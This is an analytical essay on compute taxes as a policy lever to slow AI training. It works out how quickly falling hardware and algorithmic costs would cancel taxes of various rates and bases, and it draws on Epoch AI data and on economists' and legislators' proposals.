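# Compute taxes and the falling cost of AI training

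## What a compute tax is and why falling costs matter to it

A compute tax is a tax on the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A government could charge it on the chips, the calculations they perform, the electricity they use or the text and images the models produce, and people who use the phrase often don't specify which. The idea grew out of the "robot tax" that Bill Gates suggested in 2017, and according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), it reached mainstream economic debate in the United States only in the spring of 2026. Most advocates want it to raise money or protect jobs. It could also be used to slow the development of the most capable models, but falling costs would complicate that, because training a model to any given level of ability costs less every year, with or without a tax.

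### Counting and pricing a training run

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model predicts its training data well. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, so the natural measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

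A common rule of thumb for estimating the training compute of a standard language model is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A token is a word or part of one. Two of the six operations go into predicting the token and four into working out how to correct the prediction. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only those in use count. Another method is to multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they sustained. The rule of thumb leaves out failed runs and small experiments, which a tax on every operation would cover.

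Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. The run above then takes about 4.2 million chip-hours and costs about $8.3 million. These round numbers are for illustration and cover only chip time. Salaries and data cost extra, and a compute tax would not apply to them.

This run can become cheaper in two ways. The first is better price-performance in chips, meaning that a dollar of hardware buys more computation per second. If price-performance doubles, the same 6 × 10²⁴ operations cost half as much. The second is better algorithmic efficiency, meaning that better algorithms and data bring a model to the same ability with fewer operations. If the run needs only 3 × 10²⁴ operations, its cost also halves, even if chips have not improved. The two gains multiply, so a developer with both pays about $2.1 million. The cost-decline factor is the number by which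 one year of progress divides the cost of training a model to a fixed ability. It equals the hardware factor times the algorithmic factor.

Because of algorithmic progress, a raw count of operations is a poor guide to what a training run can achieve. Researchers correct for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Suppose a developer needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain ability in 2024, and better methods had cut the requirement to a quarter of that, 2.5 × 10²⁴, by 2026. The smaller 2026 run would count as 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute in 2024 terms, but a tax at a fixed rate per raw operation would charge its developer only a quarter of what the 2024 developer paid for a model of the same ability. A developer who still used 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would have 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, the amount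 needed in 2024 to build an equally good model. A single multiplier is a simplification, since the gain can differ between tasks and between small and large runs.

### What a government could tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for local, state and federal lawmakers, from windfall profits taxes to robotaxi taxes. The options that tax compute in some form include chip tariffs and taxes on computer equipment, data-center electricity, cloud computing and tokens. When the goal is to slow training, it helps to sort possible compute taxes by the quantity taxed.

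| What the tax counts | Does training pay it? | With a fixed charge per unit, what shrinks the bill for a given ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware owned (a yearly charge on installed chips) | Yes | Faster chips; better algorithms and data |
| Hardware bought | Yes, except on chips already installed | Faster chips; better algorithms and data |
| Operations run | Yes | Better algorithms and data |
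| Electricity used | Yes | Chips that do more work per kilowatt-hour; better algorithms and data |
| Tokens sold | No | Does not apply, since training sells no tokens |

The last row matters because several politicians now favor tokens as the tax base. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax on tokens or on paid access to models falls on the use of models and misses most of the work of producing them. It might still discourage training by lowering the income a developer expects from the finished model, but that indirect pressure is weaker and slower.

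Faivre and Cen's alternative is a tax on purchases of data-center compute, which covers both training and using AI models. A large firm could avoid the tax by building its own data centers. Lawmakers could also tax the compute that firms run themselves, but Faivre and Cen note that the tax would then make sense only as a charge per unit. A company that uses its own chips pays no purchase price that could be taxed at a percentage rate.

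A compute tax can be a percentage of the price paid (economists call this "ad valorem") or a fixed number of dollars per unit, such as per chip, per operation or per kilowatt-hour (economists call this "specific"). The two can collect the same amount at first. When chip time rents for $2 an hour, a 25% tax and a 50-cent hourly charge both collect 50 cents. If the rental price of that chip falls to $1, the percentage tax collects 25 cents, while the fixed charge still collects 50 cents and has become a 50% tax.

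So a fixed tax can grow relative to prices as they fall. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, objects to token taxes for this reason and expects them to become confiscatory if token prices keep dropping. Someone who wants to slow AI might see this as an advantage. But the effect depends on the unit taxed. If a chip-hour still costs $2 but a new chip does twice as much work in that hour, a 50-cent tax per chip-hour falls by half per operation, and the developer pays less tax on the same training run. Neither form of the tax adjusts for algorithmic efficiency, because a developer who needs fewer operations buys less of whatever the government taxes.

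A compute tax needs a legal definition of compute, and Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, doubts that a statute can provide one. A chip that trains a language model should presumably count, but the same kind of chip can render a video game, and a phone that corrects spelling is computing too. Albrecht expects that firms would use relabeling to avoid a narrow definition, and that a broad definition would tax everything with a processor.

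### Taxing capital or taxing consumption

The most careful economic treatment is Korinek and Lockwood's *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026). They class a tax on computing hardware, or on computing resources generally, as a tax on capital, meaning the things that firms build to produce something else. A tax on tokens belongs with sales taxes if it applies only when a person buys an AI service for final use, so a business that uses AI to make its own products would be exempt.

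They favor the sales-tax version for the coming years and advise against the capital version. The reason is an old result in tax theory, which Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971. Under its assumptions, a government that needs revenue should leave the inputs to production alone and tax what people finally consume. Taxing an input pushes firms into costlier ways of producing, which leaves less output for the government to tax or share out. Computing hardware is such an input, and it is one that investors can choose not to build. In a plain-language companion piece, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.)

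Their advice applies only to a first stage, in which AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy makes. In a possible second stage, autonomous AI systems would use a growing share of resources themselves. Sales taxes would then miss much of the economy, and a compute tax would become one of the main tools left.

The steel comparison also has a limited purpose, which people who quote it tend to leave out. Korinek and Lockwood state that they study taxes as a source of revenue and leave aside taxes meant to change behavior, including any that would address existential risk from AI. They object that a compute tax discourages investment in AI infrastructure, but that is the intended effect for anyone who wants to slow AI down. They acknowledge that a tax on compute or tokens might steer innovation toward tools that complement workers, at least until human labor has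 lost most of its value. But the designs they recommend would do nothing to slow training, because their token tax exempts business use and they advise exempting AI development from compute taxes.

### Who wants a compute tax, and for what

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* (August 2026), Gordon and Patel complained that the debate had moved to which tax to choose before lawmakers had said what they wanted to accomplish. The complaint is fair. The public debate grew quickly after a Wall Street Journal article of May 6, 2026, which MIT's *What Is a ‘Compute Tax’ and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?* (2026) lists among its press coverage. The Journal article quoted people with different goals.

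Former presidential candidate Andrew Yang argues that the biggest AI companies pay far too little tax for the wealth they stand to gain, and that the revenue from taxing them should go directly to ordinary people. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading proponent of taxing the industry. She is among the progressives looking for ways to spread the gains of the AI boom. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for token taxes partly because automation could erode the existing tax base. But Albrecht quotes Korinek as saying that a compute tax would raise only a little revenue.

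Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, has a different aim for a compute tax, calling it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation" (quoted in Michel, *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*). He is worried about jobs, and said in an interview that spring that the current path leads to a great deal of automation and the loss of many good jobs (Curran, 2026, *AI threatens jobs with dignity, says Nobel-winning economist*).

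Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a tax that would both slow job losses and pay for a public employment program. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) answered the objection that the tax might slow the adoption of AI by calling this "a feature as much as a bug". The tax proposed in that essay, from May, would have covered the computing power used for training as well as tokens. By August, in an interview reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar was describing a bill that taxes tokens or AI revenue, whichever comes out higher. Under the bill as he described it, a developer would owe nothing for a training run until it sold something. Other federal proposals from August, surveyed in Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, would tax data centers' gross receipts or their electricity.

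A third aim, which gets much less attention in this debate, is to slow frontier training, the training of models more capable than any that exist. Johnson is concerned about firms using AI in place of people, which depends mostly on what it costs to run models. Someone who fears loss of control over AI, or its use to make weapons, cares whether a more capable model is built at all. Faivre and Cen argue in economic terms that developers collect the gains from frontier models while everyone bears the risk of catastrophe, and that developers leave this risk out when they decide how far to scale up. They think a tax should fall close to the activity when the harm arises in production and nobody can reverse it. They also concede that the expected harm is speculative and hard to quantify, which leaves a legislature with little guidance on the rate.

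The main objection to any of these measures is that more expensive computing would also hold back useful work such as drug discovery and weather forecasting. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* warns that it would also push investment abroad.

### Why falling costs matter

Falling computation prices don't necessarily undermine a tax meant only to raise money. If developers respond by spending more in total, a percentage tax collects more. Falling prices are a bigger problem for a tax meant to slow training, because they counteract the price increase it relies on.

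A 50% tax would raise the cost of the $8.3 million run to about $12.5 million. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost-decline factor is 2.5 a year. A year later, a developer could train an equally capable model for about $5 million including the tax, well below the original untaxed cost. The offset time, which is how long falling costs take to cancel the price rise, would be a little over five months. The tax would still leave the developer worse off and cause some delay, since an untaxed run would cost about $3.3 million after a year. But the delay would be only months, even though 50% is a very high rate for a tax on a business input. The case for using a compute tax to slow frontier AI depends on whether actual costs fall fast enough to cancel any rate a legislature would pass just as quickly, which is an empirical question.

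## The arithmetic of a tax against falling costs

Three numbers determine how long falling costs take to cancel a percentage tax: the hardware factor h, the algorithmic factor s and the tax rate τ. After a year, a dollar buys h times as much computation, and training a model to the same ability takes 1/s as much computation. The tax rate is a fraction, so a 25% tax has τ = 0.25.

If training to some ability costs P today, it costs P/(h × s) in a year and P/(h × s)^t after t years. The tax multiplies the price at every date by 1 + τ. Falling costs have cancelled the tax once the taxed price is back at today's untaxed price:

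P × (1 + τ) / (h × s)^t = P

P drops out, and solving for t gives the offset time in years:

t = ln(1 + τ) / ln(h × s)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and h × s is the cost-decline factor. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) also combines the two kinds of progress and calls the result "compute investment efficiency".

This example uses rough values of h = 1.5 and s = 3. According to GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, the price-performance of AI hardware doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, a factor of 1.4 a year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* estimates, with great uncertainty, that the compute language models need falls by about a factor of 3 a year. Multiplying h by s gives a cost-decline factor of 4.5.

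| Tax rate | Offset time if hardware and algorithms both improve | Offset time if only hardware improves |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8 months | 6.6 months |
| 100% | 5.5 months | 20.5 months |
| 900% | 18 months | 68 months |

Comparing a tax with chip prices alone overestimates how long its effect lasts by a factor of almost four. Higher rates also have sharply diminishing returns. Because the relationship is logarithmic, the duration depends on how many times the tax doubles the price. A 100% tax doubles the price once, and the effect lasts 5.5 months. It takes a 300% tax to double the price twice and extend the effect to 11 months, and a 700% tax to double it three times and reach 16.5 months.

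### Cancelled, but still behind

A 100% tax still matters after its offset time of 5.5 months, because the taxed price is always double the untaxed one. Suppose a training run costs $10 million today. The tax raises that to $20 million, and after 5.5 months the price is back to $10 million, but without the tax it would by then have been $5 million. After a year the run costs $4.4 million with the tax and $2.2 million without, and after two years about $990,000 and $490,000.

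The same number is also the lag the tax causes, which is the more useful meaning for slowing AI. A developer with $10 million to spend, who could have trained the model today without the tax, has to wait 5.5 months. An ability the developer could have afforded in one year, or in five, also arrives 5.5 months late. The lag lasts as long as the tax does, but it doesn't grow. On a graph with time along the bottom and cost on a logarithmic scale, a constant percentage tax shifts the line to the right without making it less steep.

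If the government repealed the tax, the price would halve immediately and the developer would be back on the untaxed path, except that it would lack whatever it would have learned from the runs it put off.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong worked this out informally in December 2022, under the post *Updating my AI timelines*. One thought that taxing GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, would delay dangerous AI fairly straightforwardly. Another asked what level of tax would delay it by even one year. A third answered that effective compute was doubling more than once a year, so even a worldwide 100% tax on AI chips would delay it by only months. That agrees with the formula, since a 100% tax cancels one doubling and a doubling took less than a year.

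Someone then suggested that slowing hardware and slowing algorithms might reinforce each other, because the two multiply. They withdrew the idea in an edit because the tax would "only move the curve rightward and delay a little", and concluded that a real slowdown needed a measure that made the curve less steep. They were right that the tax wouldn't change the slope, but the original suggestion was partly right too, because a price rise takes longer to cancel when costs fall more slowly. If another policy cut the yearly algorithmic gain from a factor of 3 to its square root, about 1.7, the lag from a 100% tax would grow from 5.5 months to nearly nine.

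Nobody in the thread calculated the tax rate needed for a one-year lag. The formula gives 1 + τ = h × s, which is a rate of 350% with these values. The post allowed for regulation of all kinds to delay transformative AI by three to ten years. A three-year lag from a tax alone would require a rate of about 9,000%. Another comment described hypothetical chip controls strict enough to cut the largest developers' effective compute by more than 99%. A 99% cut is equivalent to raising the price a hundredfold, and if it stayed at 99%, falling costs would offset it in about three years.

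One participant replied that a few months would still be quite helpful. That depends on how people use the time, which can't be calculated. But a one-time delay that short is a much weaker policy than "slowing AI down" suggests, because progress afterwards is as fast as before.

### When spending grows too

The calculation so far holds the developer's budget fixed. But the companies that train the most capable models spend more every year, which shortens the lag.

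Let g be the factor by which a developer's spending on training grows in a year. Its effective compute then grows by g × h × s. If it keeps to the same total spending after the tax arrives, each dollar buys less and its effective compute drops by a factor of 1 + τ. The time it needs to make up that drop is

lag = ln(1 + τ) / ln(g × h × s)

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. If raw compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better hardware accounts for a factor of 1.5, growth in spending accounts for the remaining factor of 3. If better algorithms contribute another factor of 3, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. At that pace, a 25% tax delays the frontier by one month, a 100% tax by 3.2 months and a 900% tax by 10.6 months. A one-year delay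 requires a 1,250% tax.

One person in the LessWrong thread asked whether "effective compute" meant the largest training runs or all the computing power in the world. The two can grow at different speeds, so the lag depends on which one a policy is meant to hold back.

In both cases, a 100% tax leaves the developer with half the effective compute it would otherwise have had. The lag is shorter when effective compute grows faster because the developer makes up the same loss in fewer months.

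Whitfill and colleagues show how different the effect would be if compute grew more slowly. They forecast the "time horizon" of AI agents, which is the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a software task (in human working time) an agent can complete with 50% reliability. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, they forecast that agents will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implied. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

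The scenario is meant mainly as an illustration, and its dates depend on a trend from 2019 to 2025, but the pattern of delays is relevant to taxes. When growth slows, each milestone is delayed by more than the one before, whereas a constant percentage tax delays them all equally. For a tax to produce growing delays, a government would have to keep raising the rate or choose a tax base on which the burden rises automatically.

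### How the tax base changes the result

Some taxes on compute grow relative to its price as that price falls. Suppose a government charges a fixed amount per operation, set at 25% of today's price, and hardware progress lowers the price by a factor of 1.5 each year. The charge would be 37.5% of the price after one year, 56% after two, and 84% after three. After ten years, if the trend held that long, it would be more than 1,400%.

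This tax flattens the curve. Once the charge makes up most of what a developer pays for an operation, cheaper chips hardly help, and the cost of a given ability falls only as fast as algorithms improve. With these values, the yearly decline slows from a factor of 4.5 toward a factor of 3. The lag grows from 1.8 months at the start to 4.9 months after three years, and in the long run it grows by about 3.2 months a year. The forum argument that a tax moves the curve without changing its slope is therefore correct for percentage taxes but not for every compute tax.

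Algorithmic gains still reduce the tax bill. At s = 3, the bill for training to a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. Irwin and colleagues see the same weakness in FLOP taxes on the use of models, and count it as a point in favor of token taxes. If a provider halves the operations its model needs for the same 1,000 tokens, it pays half as much FLOP tax on them, although the output can replace just as much human work.

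Hardware progress can also weaken charges on chips or electricity. The table below compares six taxes that each start at 25% of the price of computing and shows where each stands after three years, with h = 1.5 and s = 3. The assumptions about chips and electricity are illustrative.

| Tax, starting at 25% of the price of computing | Share of the price after three years | Tax bill for a fixed ability (at the start = 100) | Lag after three years |
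|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the price | 25% | 1.1 | 1.8 months |
| Fixed amount per operation | 84% | 3.7 | 4.9 months |
| Fixed amount per chip; chips get 1.5 times faster a year at the same price | 25% | 1.1 | 1.8 months |
| Fixed amount per chip; chips get twice as fast a year and cost a third more | 11% | 0.5 | 0.8 months |
| Fixed amount per kilowatt-hour; each kilowatt-hour does 1.4 times more work a year | 31% | 1.3 | 2.1 months |
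| Fixed amount per unit of effective compute | about 2,300% | 100 | 25 months |

A fee per chip does no better than a percentage tax if new chips are faster but cost the same. If chip makers put more computing power into each chip and charge more for it, the fee does worse, because a developer needs fewer chips for the same work. Over time, the fee would favor large, expensive chips over small ones, which is probably unintended.

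A charge per kilowatt-hour holds its value only if energy efficiency improves no faster than price-performance. It also has to be very large to matter. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and uses 8 cents of electricity, or one kilowatt-hour, in each hour. Electricity is 4% of the rental price, so even a 50% tax on it would raise the price of computing by only 2%, which falling costs would cancel in about five days. To match a 25% tax on computing, the charge would have to be 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than six times the price of the electricity.

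Only the tax in the last row of the table, a fixed charge per unit of effective compute, puts a floor under the cost of a given ability. Neither better chips nor better algorithms can push that cost below 25% of what it was when the tax began. But to levy the charge, a tax authority would need a measure of algorithmic efficiency that it could apply and defend.

Sammet and Wale wrote a tax proposal for a hackathon on policies to slow progress toward artificial general intelligence. Their tax depends on the number of parameters in a model multiplied by the amount of training data. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly proportional to that product, so the tax works much like a fixed charge per operation. In their example, the tax on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text is $1 billion, which they put at 200 times the cost of the training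 run.

That is a 20,000% tax. As a percentage of the price, it would have an offset time of about three and a half years. As a fixed charge, it would have an offset time of about 4.8 years at s = 3, because better algorithms alone would have to shrink the tax on the run to the run's old cost. Sammet and Wale evidently saw the problem, because they want the constants in their formula "continuously adjusted" as the technology advances, but they don't tie the adjustment to any measured trend.

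They also considered whether the tax should rise more than proportionally with model size, to target the most dangerous models. Suppose a model would owe $1 trillion, and a new method then achieves the same ability with half as many parameters. Under a proportional tax, the bill falls to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive. Under a steeply rising tax, it might fall by a factor of a million. A threshold has a similar weakness. If a tax exempts small training runs, as Sammet and Wale suggest, a run that uses nine times the exempt amount today would be exempt after two years, since better algorithms would have cut the compute it needs threefold each year.

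Faivre and Cen advise setting a corrective tax close to the harm that one more unit of the taxed activity causes. For frontier training, this is a separate reason to raise the rate over time. If the danger comes from what a model can do, and each operation adds three times as much capability as it did a year before, the harm per operation has also roughly tripled. A rate that was correct in the first year would be about a third of the right size in the second.

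### Rates that keep pace

If a government would rather use a percentage tax, it can index the rate. Say it wants the cost of a fixed ability to fall by a factor of d each year, when technology would lower it by h × s. The rate after t years then has to satisfy

1 + τ = (h × s / d)^t

The value of d is 1 if the goal is to keep the cost from falling at all, and the square root of h × s, here about 2.1, if the goal is to halve the logarithmic rate of decline. With that rate halved, each calendar year brings half a year's worth of the usual progress, so costs fall 9.5-fold over three years instead of 91-fold.

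| Goal | Rate after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the cost of a fixed ability constant | about 350% | about 1,900% | about 9,000% |
| Halve the logarithmic rate of decline | about 110% | about 350% | about 850% |

Both schedules start from no tax at all. The more modest goal passes 100% within the first year.

By the end of the first schedule, the computing for a training run that initially cost $10 million costs about $110,000, and the developer pays $9.9 million in tax on it. Any developer who could do the work on untaxed chips would save 99% of the bill. One commenter in the LessWrong thread raised this problem for an ordinary GPU tax, noting that it would give an advantage to companies that design and sell AI chips in countries without it. A developer may not bother to move to avoid a 25% tax, but is very unlikely to stay and pay 9,000%.

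The tax rate would also need frequent revision, because 1 + τ has to rise by about 13% every month to hold the cost steady. If a legislature revised the rate once a year, the cost would fall 4.5-fold between revisions and then jump back up, so developers would train in the weeks before each revision.

Even if a tax held the cost of effective compute constant, the frontier would keep advancing as long as budgets grew. A developer whose spending triples every year would still triple its effective compute. Preventing that growth as well would take tax rates of about 1,250%, 18,000% and 246,000% after one, two and three years, which would amount to a ban. A cap on the operations in a training run would achieve the same result more directly, although it would have to shrink by a factor of 3 every year to offset improvements in algorithms.

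A charge per operation could be raised less steeply than a percentage tax, because a fixed amount does not shrink as hardware gets cheaper. To hold the cost of a fixed ability constant, the charge would have to be about 2.3 times today's price of an operation after one year, 8.6 times after two and 27 times after three. After that, it would roughly triple each year, in step with algorithmic progress alone. Developers would pay the same total as under the percentage tax. Legislators would have to track only algorithmic progress instead of both trends, but it is the harder of the two to measure.

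Errors in measuring s compound each year. Suppose the government assumes s = 3 and follows the first schedule in the table, but algorithms actually improve tenfold a year. After three years, the cost of a fixed ability, which the tax was supposed to hold constant, has fallen to 2.7% of its starting level. If algorithms improve only twofold a year, the cost has risen to 3.4 times its starting level. Either error is plausible. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of about 10 for s, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. The post gives its author's views, not Epoch AI's.

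### Where the assumptions push the result

The formula assumes that trends stay constant. This assumption matters most for s. With h at 1.5, the lag from a 100% tax at a fixed budget is 7.6 months if s is 2, about three months if it is 10, and under two months if it is 50. If progress slows, a constant tax causes a longer lag than the formula implies. Growth in spending might slow first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that economic uncertainty and longer development cycles will soon slow the growth in compute. That would lengthen the lag at the frontier from 3.2 months toward the 5.5 months for a developer with a flat budget.

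A less obvious source of error is the calculations' assumption that developers spend the same total with the tax as without it. The lag is longer if they decide a taxed run is no longer worth the money and cut back further, and shorter if they pay extra to avoid falling behind a competitor. If they buy every operation they had planned and absorb the full tax, there is no lag.

Epoch AI argues that algorithmic progress leads to more spending on compute. Developers who spend more when training gets cheaper should also spend less when a tax makes it more expensive, so this response to price should not shorten the lag the tax causes. Suppose they buy four times as much effective compute whenever its price halves. A 100% tax then cuts their purchases to a quarter, and falling costs return them to their original level in the same 5.5 months as before. Spending shortens the lag only when it grows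 for other reasons, such as investors' confidence in AI.

The formula also treats algorithmic progress as unaffected by the tax. The resulting error could go in either direction and may be the largest of all. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), hardware limits could meaningfully slow AI if new algorithms need a matching increase in compute, but would do much less if researchers can find good ones without it.

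Whitfill and colleagues' model takes the first view. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute available for experiments, and on how much harder new ideas have become to find. A tax on all computing then hits twice, because it shrinks both the training run and the research behind it. In the long run the yearly rate of improvement depends on how fast experimental compute grows, and a constant percentage tax leaves that growth alone. So even here the curve shifts without flattening, though it shifts further. Everything now follows from compute, so the whole frontier falls behind by as long as the tax sets back compute itself. If raw compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a 100% tax causes a lag of 5.5 months instead of 3.2. (The figure matches the one for a fixed budget only because both illustrative growth factors happen to be 4.5.)

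Indexing also looks more feasible in this model. Halving the growth of raw compute also halves the growth of ability, which requires the tax rates in the second row of the table above, about 110%, 350% and 850%. If algorithms instead advance regardless of the tax, halving the frontier's growth in effective compute requires rates of about 270%, 1,250% and 4,900%. The difference narrows when Whitfill and colleagues add human labor to the model, because halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Their model leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up research so much that compute stops being the constraint, in which case a compute tax would have less effect.

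But a tax also makes efficiency more valuable. Faivre and Cen expect that taxing data centers' electricity or water may encourage companies to develop more efficient training methods, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) treats penalizing inefficiency as the purpose of such a tax. That is a benefit if the goal is to save energy, but a serious problem if the goal is to slow AI, because it makes training costs fall faster. Suppose a 25% tax pushed developers to work harder on algorithms and raised s from 3 to 3.5. After about 17 months, training to a given ability would cost less with the tax than without it. Nobody knows whether a tax would have an effect of this size, but even a modest effect would make the delay temporary, and developers would eventually be further ahead than they would have been without the tax.

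Finally, the formula assumes that the tax applies to all of a developer's computing and raises its price by the full rate. Both assumptions overstate the tax's effect. If half of the computing runs on chips that escape the tax, because they are already installed or in another country, a 100% tax raises the average price by only 50% and the lag drops from 5.5 months to 3.2. Developers would then move more work to the untaxed chips. Spending on salaries and data doesn't change the offset time if it stays flat, because the developer's total cost returns to its old level exactly when the computing bill does. It does make the tax a smaller part of the decision whether to train a model at all.

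Sellers might also absorb some of the tax. A chip maker with wide profit margins could respond to a 25% tax by cutting its price by 10%. Its customers would then pay 12.5% more than before, and falling costs would cancel that increase in about four weeks.

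## How fast the price of AI hardware has fallen

The hardware factor of 1.5 a year used so far is close to the best current estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into building AI, studied the AI chips sold from 2023 through 2025. It found that the average dollar spent on them bought about 49% more performance each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

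Epoch had sales and price data for 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, it added up the performance of all the chips sold and divided the total by what buyers spent, in constant 2025 dollars. (Without the inflation adjustment, performance per dollar grew 45% a year.) Chips that sell widely therefore count most in the average. This weighting suits a question about taxes, because an efficient chip that hardly anyone can buy does little to lower the cost of training.

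The gains were uneven. This table averages Epoch's quarterly data and compares each quarter with the H100, the Nvidia chip that accounted for most of the spending in 2023 and 2024. Blackwell, sold as the GB200 and GB300, is the Nvidia generation that followed the H100.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
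| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Until mid-2024, average performance per dollar grew by 6% a year, because most spending went to the same chip, the H100. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Most had switched by the last quarter of 2025, when average performance per dollar rose by less than 3% from the previous quarter.

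The trend is based on 12 quarters with a single changeover, so it is sensitive to how one fits the line. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives 40% a year instead of 49%.

If only chips were getting cheaper, the time needed to offset a 25% tax would depend heavily on how fast their prices fell, from nearly four years at the 6% pace to about four months at the doubling pace. If algorithms also cut the compute needed threefold a year, the offset time is 2.3 months at the slow pace and 1.5 months at the fast one. Across Epoch's whole confidence interval, it ranges only from 1.9 months to 1.7.

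### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper

Chips handle numbers in formats of different lengths. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit number, but a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second. To compare chips fairly, Epoch multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second gets the same score as one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. US export controls use the same measure, called Total Processing Performance.

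At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e scored 2.5 times as high per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 scored nearly twice as high. Much of that gap comes from the prices Epoch had to use. Nvidia sells its chips to other companies, so its prices include its profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so Epoch counted what they pay their manufacturing partners. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75% for the second quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, so its products cost it a quarter of what customers paid. If that margin held for the GB300 and customers could buy it at cost, its score per dollar would be four times as high, exceeding those of both rivals.

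A percentage tax on chip purchases would turn this quirk of measurement into a real advantage for Google. For the same peak performance, Google would owe about 40% as much tax on its own chips as another company would owe on GB300s. With a fixed charge per operation, both would owe the same amount for the same amount of computation. Google has since begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and Epoch AI plans to switch to the average price that all TPU customers pay.

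### An older, slower estimate

An earlier study by Epoch AI covered 470 models of graphics chip released between 2006 and 2021. Their performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a rise of about 33% a year. For 26 models that researchers had used in machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, or 40% a year, which matches the factor of 1.4 in GovAI's work. Epoch concluded then that a doubling time under two years was implausible, but its newer estimate is 1.7 years.

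Part of the difference comes from weighting. The older study counted every model once, however many units it sold, and included gaming cards. An average weighted by spending rises when chips improve, but also when buyers switch to better existing chips. Epoch suspected that such a switch had inflated the older figure for machine-learning chips, so it considered 2.5 years more reliable.

The older study also measured performance on 32-bit numbers. *GPU computational performance per dollar*, an Our World in Data chart that uses the same measure, notes that AI training typically uses shorter formats, which run faster. It's unclear how much difference this makes. Among 91 chips in the older data with 16-bit figures, the doubling time was 2.3 years, close to that of the rest.

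A longer comparison suggests that the changeover to Blackwell chips isn't the main cause. Epoch compares the GB300 with the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and has about 200 times the performance, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times as high. Over nine years, that is again a gain of 49% a year. From the P100 to the H100 as sold in early 2023, before any Blackwell chips, performance per dollar rose about 45% a year. These comparisons are only a rough check because they use single chips from one company.

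*Trends in AI*, an Epoch AI dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold, which implies about 43% more compute per dollar each year. All of these figures are compatible with a hardware factor between 1.4 and 1.5. The confidence intervals of the old and new studies overlap, so the studies don't establish that progress has sped up.

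### A flat fee per chip

The P100 and the GB300 also show how a flat fee on every chip, the simplest hardware tax, could shrink relative to the price of a chip. Suppose, for illustration, that a P100 cost $8,000 in 2025 dollars, and that a government introduced a fee of $2,000 per chip in 2016 and raised it only with inflation. The fee would have started at 25% of the price of a P100. A GB300 would cost $44,000, so by 2025 the same fee would be 4.5% of its price.

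The fee per operation would have fallen much more. A GB300 has the performance of 200 P100s, so the fee on one P100's worth of performance would have fallen from $2,000 to $10.

The fee would have made the price of computing fall faster. The price of one P100's worth of performance would have fallen 43-fold with the fee, from $10,000 to $230, compared with 36-fold without it, from $8,000 to $220. A developer would still have paid more at every date, but the extra cost would have shrunk from 25% to under 5%.

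| Tax that starts at 25% of the P100's price | Share of the GB300's price | Tax per unit of performance (2016 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee per chip | 4.5% | 0.5 |
| Percentage of the price | 25% | 2.7 |
| Fixed amount per unit of rated performance | about 900% | 100 |

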